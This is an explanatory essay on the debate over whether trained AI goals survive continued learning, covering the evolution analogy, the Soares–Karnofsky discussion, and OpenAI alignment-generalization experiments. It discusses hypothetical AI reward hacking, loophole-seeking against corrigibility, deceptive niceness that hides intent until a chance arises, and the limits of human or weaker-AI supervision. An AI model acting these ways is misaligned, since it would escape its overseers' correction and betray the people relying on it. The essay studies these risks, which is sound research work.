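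Soares grants that people love their children, but doubts they would stop if the children gave up their genomes. Loving one's children has so far gone along with passing on one's genes, but in future it might not. Soares also concludes that if an AI valued goodness only the way humans value fitness, the future would not be very good. He acknowledges that this conclusion is more controversial. It depends on his view that small differences between goals become large once a powerful system pursues them to extremes.

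Sotala disputes the description of what evolution selected for. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter in colour. All 36 of the lightest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the colour gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. Sotala argues that natural selection similarly favoured particular human traits, such as wanting children and caring for them, and that we still have those traits.

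Sotala also denies that modern contraception broke a link between sex and surviving children. Foragers have long limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Humans have always weighed children against other things, and perhaps still do in much the same way. An AI trained towards one constant goal, without competing desires, might therefore keep to it even better than we have kept to ours.

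This is a good answer to the claim that humans have abandoned everything evolution gave them, but Soares doesn't need that claim. In the discussion below the essay, Sotala accepted the weaker claim that a drive can persist while its consequences move away from its original purpose, and rejected only the stronger inference that an AI's behaviour will by default become unrecognizable. A commenter replied that the weaker claim was all the pessimists had ever needed. That claim is enough to make training look unreliable, but not to predict how large the error will be.

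Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures humans' success by the number of copies of their genes, and finds more than 10,000 times as many as expected for a typical great ape. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually destroyed a species' ability to reproduce, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs. Critics answered that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms everyone, carriers included, can spread until the species dies out. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure.

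Grace takes a still broader view, in which natural selection favours whatever continues to exist, and humanity may fill the galaxy. But survival is useful for almost any goal, so a species could spread across the galaxy for reasons of its own. Its success would not show that it had kept the aims its designer intended.

Byrnes thinks the question of whether Ev should be pleased has no answer. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she had cared about heredity of any kind or about DNA in particular. Either wish would have led her to design the same humans, and since she is fictional, readers can choose which one she had. But he thinks they cannot reasonably deny that she would be surprised, and programmers may be surprised by their AIs in the same way.

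This avoids an argument that nobody could win, but it also supports only part of the pessimists' conclusion. A surprise may be pleasant, and a designer can fail to predict many details and still get the outcome that matters most. The story gives us reason to be unsure what an AI will want after long independent learning, but a further argument is needed to show that the result would probably be catastrophic.

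### What survived, and what better designers might do

One reader pressed this point, noting that people in 2025 still avoid injury, although the dangers now include cars. The reader thought that if developers did as well with an AGI, it might do many strange things without setting out to exterminate anyone, because nearly all AI training would strongly reinforce a rule against killing people.

The example is encouraging, but Ev built a drive against pain, which is only a sign of injury. People have since invented drugs that relieve pain without healing the injury. A rule against killing could fail in a similar way if training reinforced some sign of human safety, such as reports that everyone is well. Strong reinforcement doesn't guarantee that the rule will last, because that depends on what the AI has learned to care about.

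The same reader observed that societies correct harmful habits. Nicotine use spread widely and then declined, and social media use might do the same. This counts against a steady slide into reward hacking. But people gave up smoking because they cared about their health, and they have made no comparable effort to raise their genetic fitness. A society of AIs might also correct its bad habits by its own standards, which would help us only if those standards were already good.

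Another objection is that Ev was foolish, because anyone could have guessed that creatures who like sugar would invent ice cream. Byrnes hopes AI developers will do better, but expects some of them not to. He says the AI researcher Yann LeCun keeps proposing drives that would obviously produce a callous, power-seeking AI, even after people have pointed this out. He also thinks ice cream looks predictable mainly in hindsight. An AGI could invent technologies and ways of changing society that its designers had never considered, so the designers could not check each drive against all of them.

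Unlike Ev, developers can test an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, and examine its internal workings before release. Byrnes supports such tests but doesn't think they can justify high confidence. He has seen an enormous amount of human behaviour and can observe his own mind from the inside, but still has very little idea what humanity will be like in the far future. A test can show what an AI wants now, but not what it will want after years of learning things that nobody knew at the time of the test, just as the humans' passing Ev's test in Africa didn't show what they would want later. A company that wants an AI to run a business needs it to keep learning such things.

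These limits apply most strongly to a system that people release and leave alone. Developers could instead keep testing the system as it learns, which raises the question of supervision again.

### The analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarizes the argument as the claim that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other circumstances. Nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like enormous tails. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for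 them became a large one once people could make Oreos and Doritos.

The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, accepts that natural selection and gradient descent work differently, but argues that the differences make things worse. A human's design had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so a simple way to make people seem honest was to make some of them actually value honesty. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly and can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that talks like a friend without being one, just as an AI can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

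This argument is more specific than the one about ice cream, and it explains why friendly conversation is weak evidence of friendly motives. But it also weakens the evolutionary precedent. If human kindness depended on such particular features of natural selection, human appetites may have too, and they would then be a poorer guide to what an AI will want.

Critics said that the book relies too heavily on the analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer the analogy instead of a theory that data could test. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls their central claim, that AIs will be seriously misaligned however people train them, "barely justified". According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, evolution has no goals for humans to betray, and trained AIs now provide better evidence. Byrnes's story avoids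 the objection about goals because Ev has one, but it doesn't meet the demand for evidence, since thinking about Ev can't show how a particular AI's motives will develop.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes replacing natural selection with a breeder, who chooses animals for the traits people want. This fits AI training better in one respect, because developers also look at what they have produced and try again. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can notice a vicious one and stop breeding from it. Ev did something similar while adjusting her design in Africa, but she then went away for 100,000 years, whereas the breeder stays with the dogs.

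## Would trained aims survive the loop?

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the dispute to whether people supervise an AI as it makes discoveries. A breeder who stays with the dogs can correct mistakes that Ev never saw. Optimists tend to picture people working alongside an AI and approving each step. The people can say what they want done with each discovery, and Pope and Millidge may well be right that people can judge a discovery they could not have made. Pessimists picture an AI that goes through many rounds of discovery on its own, each changing its concepts and options. Nobody has told it what to do about most of what it finds, so its actions depend on the motives it already has.

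Byrnes is sceptical of three hopes: that people will keep up with the AI, that it will stay obedient even if they fall behind, and that developers will give it better motives than Ev gave humans.

### Can people keep up?

Byrnes thinks much of the optimism comes from the way people already work step by step with language models. He likes this arrangement but doesn't expect it to last, because people will no longer have to be involved once an AI can select good ideas and build on them alone.

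This matters for a popular plan to have AIs do alignment research. Byrnes accepts that better tools might make human researchers about 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain, or replacing the researchers, would require an AI that can run the three-part loop by itself, which is the kind of AI the research is meant to make safe. He calls counting on such help before the dangerous change a chicken-and-egg error.

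The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Dynomight estimates that the overall gain in mathematics is also about 50%, and people still choose the problems. But OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in days, and nobody has shown that they kept what they learned. So AIs can apparently replace researchers on a well-defined problem before they have the whole loop, which weakens Byrnes's claim. Alignment is a harder case, because nothing can confirm that an AI will stay safe the way a proof checker can confirm a theorem.

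One reader suggested correcting an AI so often that it has little room to drift between corrections. Byrnes agreed that this would prevent a sharp left turn if AIs always had the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but he called that assumption dubious. Another reader proposed that people ask the AI what would happen if they gave it a certain goal, then use their own judgement. Byrnes replied that the AI must decide which consequences to mention and which comparisons to draw, and those decisions already depend on values. He argued that nobody is in control if the AI has the understanding and the human has the good taste.

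Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that using trusted, weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones won't help much either. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor would need to learn the background to judge any one decision, so checking even 0.1% of the decisions would take almost as much work as redoing the project. Learning the background may also shift the supervisor's own motives, for the same reasons. The objection applies mainly to AIs that learn continuously. A model that starts every task with the same weights is easier to check.

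### Would obedience last?

An AI assigned to design proteins might apply its inventiveness only to proteins, not to its own motives. Its obedience could then survive any number of discoveries. Byrnes worries that the AI would also invent new ways to satisfy its drives, just as people who once climbed hills for the view can now play *Zelda*. He thinks its obedience might last, but that we shouldn't assume it will, and he would want to know how the AI acquired the loop before saying more.

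Soares is more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) summarizes their discussion of a hypothetical training method, which Karnofsky chose because it seemed fairly safe. Developers build a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, then use some ten rounds of reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to make it imitate a human alignment researcher called Alice. Both men assume that the model can do important research and agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

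Soares expects the imitation to go wrong when Alice does something new. Suppose she has worked out what every neuron in a network does and must decide what to do next. The model has no past example that shows what she will choose. To predict her, it has to learn the general habits of effective people, such as acquiring knowledge and options, removing obstacles, and asking what they are really trying to achieve. That last habit can lead someone to decide that they never cared about X, only about Y, and a model with the same habit may reach conclusions about its own goals that nobody intended.

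Soares also thinks the model would learn these habits well before it learned a dependable aversion to obviously dangerous acts. Its training text is full of people pursuing goals, but Alice's decency is harder to infer because other motives would explain the same conduct. Even if she wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, since that is a poor way to get paperclips. As in Soares's earlier argument, the model would learn from experience when it failed to gain knowledge or options, but not when it was wrong about which acts are forbidden.

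Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. Karnofsky found it plausible but much less likely. He thought avoiding egregious acts was a fairly low bar, and that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many ways and barely reflecting on its goals. Neither had experimental evidence. Soares's confidence came largely from repeatedly imagining how such training would go, and he admitted that this is hard to settle because the details are made up.

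A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* applied the worry to corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let the people in charge correct it, change it or shut it down. If they ask an AI to work out how to achieve corrigibility, it might find that the original definition is impossible to satisfy. A good researcher would then ask why they wanted corrigibility and how else they could get what they wanted. An AI that treats its own instructions this way will tend to look for loopholes. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, explaining that Soares sees abandoning wrong ideas as the slowest part of research, whereas the commenter thought it was finding the few useful ideas among enormously many possibilities.

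As a test, Karnofsky proposed that Soares should become more optimistic if an AI trained roughly like those of 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper without disaster. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no comparable alignment research. AI-led mathematics in 2026 arguably meets the first part of this condition, so a continued lack of good AI-led alignment research would now support Soares's view.

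### Would obedience be enough?

Byrnes argues that even lasting obedience from AIs would not secure a good future. He thinks that for some research on dangerous viruses, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs any benefit. Governments permit this work and often pay for it, so the problem comes from human preferences rather than a lack of technical skill. An AI could try to persuade governments to stop, but a powerful AI could also persuade people of false and harmful things. We would have to rely on its judgement about what to argue for, and it could not have got that judgement from those same preferences.

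A reader replied that people could tell obedient AIs to run the persuasion campaign. Byrnes answered that this assumes unusually wise users. Another reader disagreed and said that an ordinary user would only need to ask how to prevent risks to humanity's survival, and the AI would suggest the campaign. Byrnes pointed out that many rich people already employ clever research assistants and that "approximately zero" of them ask for this. He expects that if the AI proposed mass persuasion, the user would remember the films in which that goes badly and refuse.

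The second reader noted that research on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war already receives serious attention, and that the heads of AI companies don't want to die either. These examples show that Byrnes exaggerated how little people care about such risks. But his virus example still holds, because the governments that pay for pandemic research may also pay for the dangerous experiments.

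### Could developers choose better motives than Ev did?

Ev never made people want genetic fitness itself. Developers might do better by giving an AI a goal in terms of a concept it has already learned. One reader described a version Byrnes had proposed, in which developers get a trained AI to think about human flourishing, then set the part of the system that evaluates plans to value that thought as highly as possible.

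Readers offered two reasons to expect this to work better than Ev's drives. First, Ev gave humans a few crude desires, whereas language models learn from the detail in millions of personal stories, judges' decisions, thousands of philosophy books and long debates about how AIs should behave. Second, concepts apply in more situations than sensations do. Ev's reward for sweetness responded to both ice cream and fruit, but a person who cares about health as a concept can distinguish them.

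Byrnes replied that the first reader had missed his main concern, which was whether the motive would survive the AI's own discoveries. A detailed description of human values helps an AI understand them but doesn't make them permanent. The point about concepts is stronger, since it explains how a motive could apply to situations nobody foresaw. But concepts also change as a thinker learns. An AI that came to understand minds very differently might no longer mean by "flourishing" what its makers meant. Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction." They would have to keep working through unlimited rounds of discovery without later correction, and there is no historical precedent for this, because Ev didn't try to fix a learned concept as a permanent goal.

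A couple of days after publishing the essay, Byrnes commented that it hadn't quite captured the optimists who expect language models to scale up to AGI. They think developers can make obedience an explicit goal that will last while the AI works on assigned tasks. Some would let the AI do whatever jobs the economy demands. Byrnes objected that less obedient AIs would then earn more money and control more resources. Others would have the AI work out how to build AIs with good values of their own. Byrnes thought judging such proposals requires ethical taste, which obedience doesn't supply. He also expected training methods to change before AIs had the full loop, perhaps leaving developers with less direct control over motives.

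### Trusting AIs with human-like drives

Byrnes adds a fourth possibility, which he calls a cop-out. If nobody can predict where an AI's learning will lead, people could choose a process they trust and accept the result. We already do this with our children. Each generation develops ideas its parents couldn't have foreseen, and most parents are content to leave the future to them. Developers could give AIs social and moral drives that resemble ours in some respects, then define "good" as whatever those AIs come to want after learning and reflection. Byrnes doesn't think current training does this by default. The comparison with children also assumes that developers can build in human social instincts, which children inherit but nobody yet knows how to give an AI.

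Carlsmith argues that safe AIs don't need such human-like motives. He accepts that a very powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a worthless future. But he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or to resist shutdown, even if strange drives make them refuse. Image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. An AI's motives could likewise be alien as long as it behaved safely whenever it had a chance to do serious harm.

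Carlsmith therefore keeps the option of correcting the AI, which Byrnes's fourth possibility gives up, and so relies less on the AI having good values. Byrnes partly agrees. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that an AI could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, just as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one. But Carlsmith admits that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out. He also thinks that depending on alien motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He wants to use such AIs to make later ones safer, and then move quickly to a better arrangement.

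### What alignment training has achieved so far

Experiments can at least show whether good behaviour spreads beyond the situations developers train for. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an attempt at OpenAI to reinforce fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. They wrote synthetic conversations set in twelve fields, with criteria for a good answer to each. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant should withdraw the claim.

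The team used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and ordinary data for the rest. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing but only on ordinary data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that others had built independently. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

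In a more demanding version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks and deception in its written reasoning. Overlap in subject matter can't easily explain that, so the training seems to have changed a more general tendency. The model trained in all the fields also held up better when the researchers deliberately taught it to give bad medical answers, although they say they have not yet isolated the cause. This second result comes closer to Byrnes's question, because the later training was pushing against the earlier aims.

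A second OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had a disappointing result. It built on work by Tice and colleagues, who had trained models on stories and articles about AIs choosing between good and bad behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, Tice's models chose the good action about 75% of the time after training on texts about well-behaved AIs and about 60% after training on texts about badly behaved ones.

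OpenAI tried this on a model similar in size to its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no separate safety training. The expected differences appeared on questions closely related to the documents. But in ordinary conversation, the first two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models carried out tasks step by step as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

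The two OpenAI results are compatible. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour during reinforcement learning, while the other team gave the model examples of it beforehand and then trained for something else. The second result suggests that later training can outweigh a disposition learned earlier. In an AI with the full loop, the later training would come from its own discoveries.

Neither experiment involved such an AI, so by Byrnes's reasoning they can't settle the dispute. But they provide some evidence, because the optimists' case would be much weaker if training in health had failed to improve behaviour elsewhere. A closer test would let a model learn from its own work for months, without correction by its developers, and repeat the same alignment tests throughout.

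### Byrnes's later arguments

By June 2025, Byrnes's conclusions had become more pessimistic. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that, without a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. He calls it bizarrely over-optimistic to put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% or lower.

Much of this pessimism comes from a different argument. Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly nice because they get most of their abilities from imitating human writing, and they pick up niceness the same way. He expects AGI to work more like the brain and learn through reinforcement. If such an AI saw someone queue for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream but wouldn't come to want to fit in or be kind to that person. People want these things because they have social instincts, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward function.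 The AI's aims could therefore be bad from the start. The loop would make matters worse, but it would not be the main source of danger.

Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He expects programmers to choose an AI's innate drives directly, as Ev did, and he doesn't think an AI's values must match ours so exactly.

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) extends the argument to language models. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Byrnes argues that if the models continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and another kind of AI will overtake them. Otherwise, developers will make them choose actions by their expected results, which he thinks would make them ruthless by default. In a comment, he returns to his sealed box of language models and adds that, over centuries of learning, whatever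 process selected which new ideas to keep would gradually weaken the influence of human writing.

A reader objected that humans also choose actions by their results, but their social instincts restrain them. If models have picked up similar instincts through imitation, developers might be able to build continual learning on top of them. The reader thought this was possible in principle, but expected developers to produce ruthless AIs by accident unless they were very skilful or very lucky.

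The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues somewhat supports the reader's more hopeful suggestion, since a small share of well-chosen rewards reduced cheating and deception during training that also rewarded competence. Byrnes had already accepted that better training could reduce the harm done by rewarding success. But he also warned that a sincerely nice AI and one waiting for a chance to misbehave act the same way until that chance comes. Testing behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish them.
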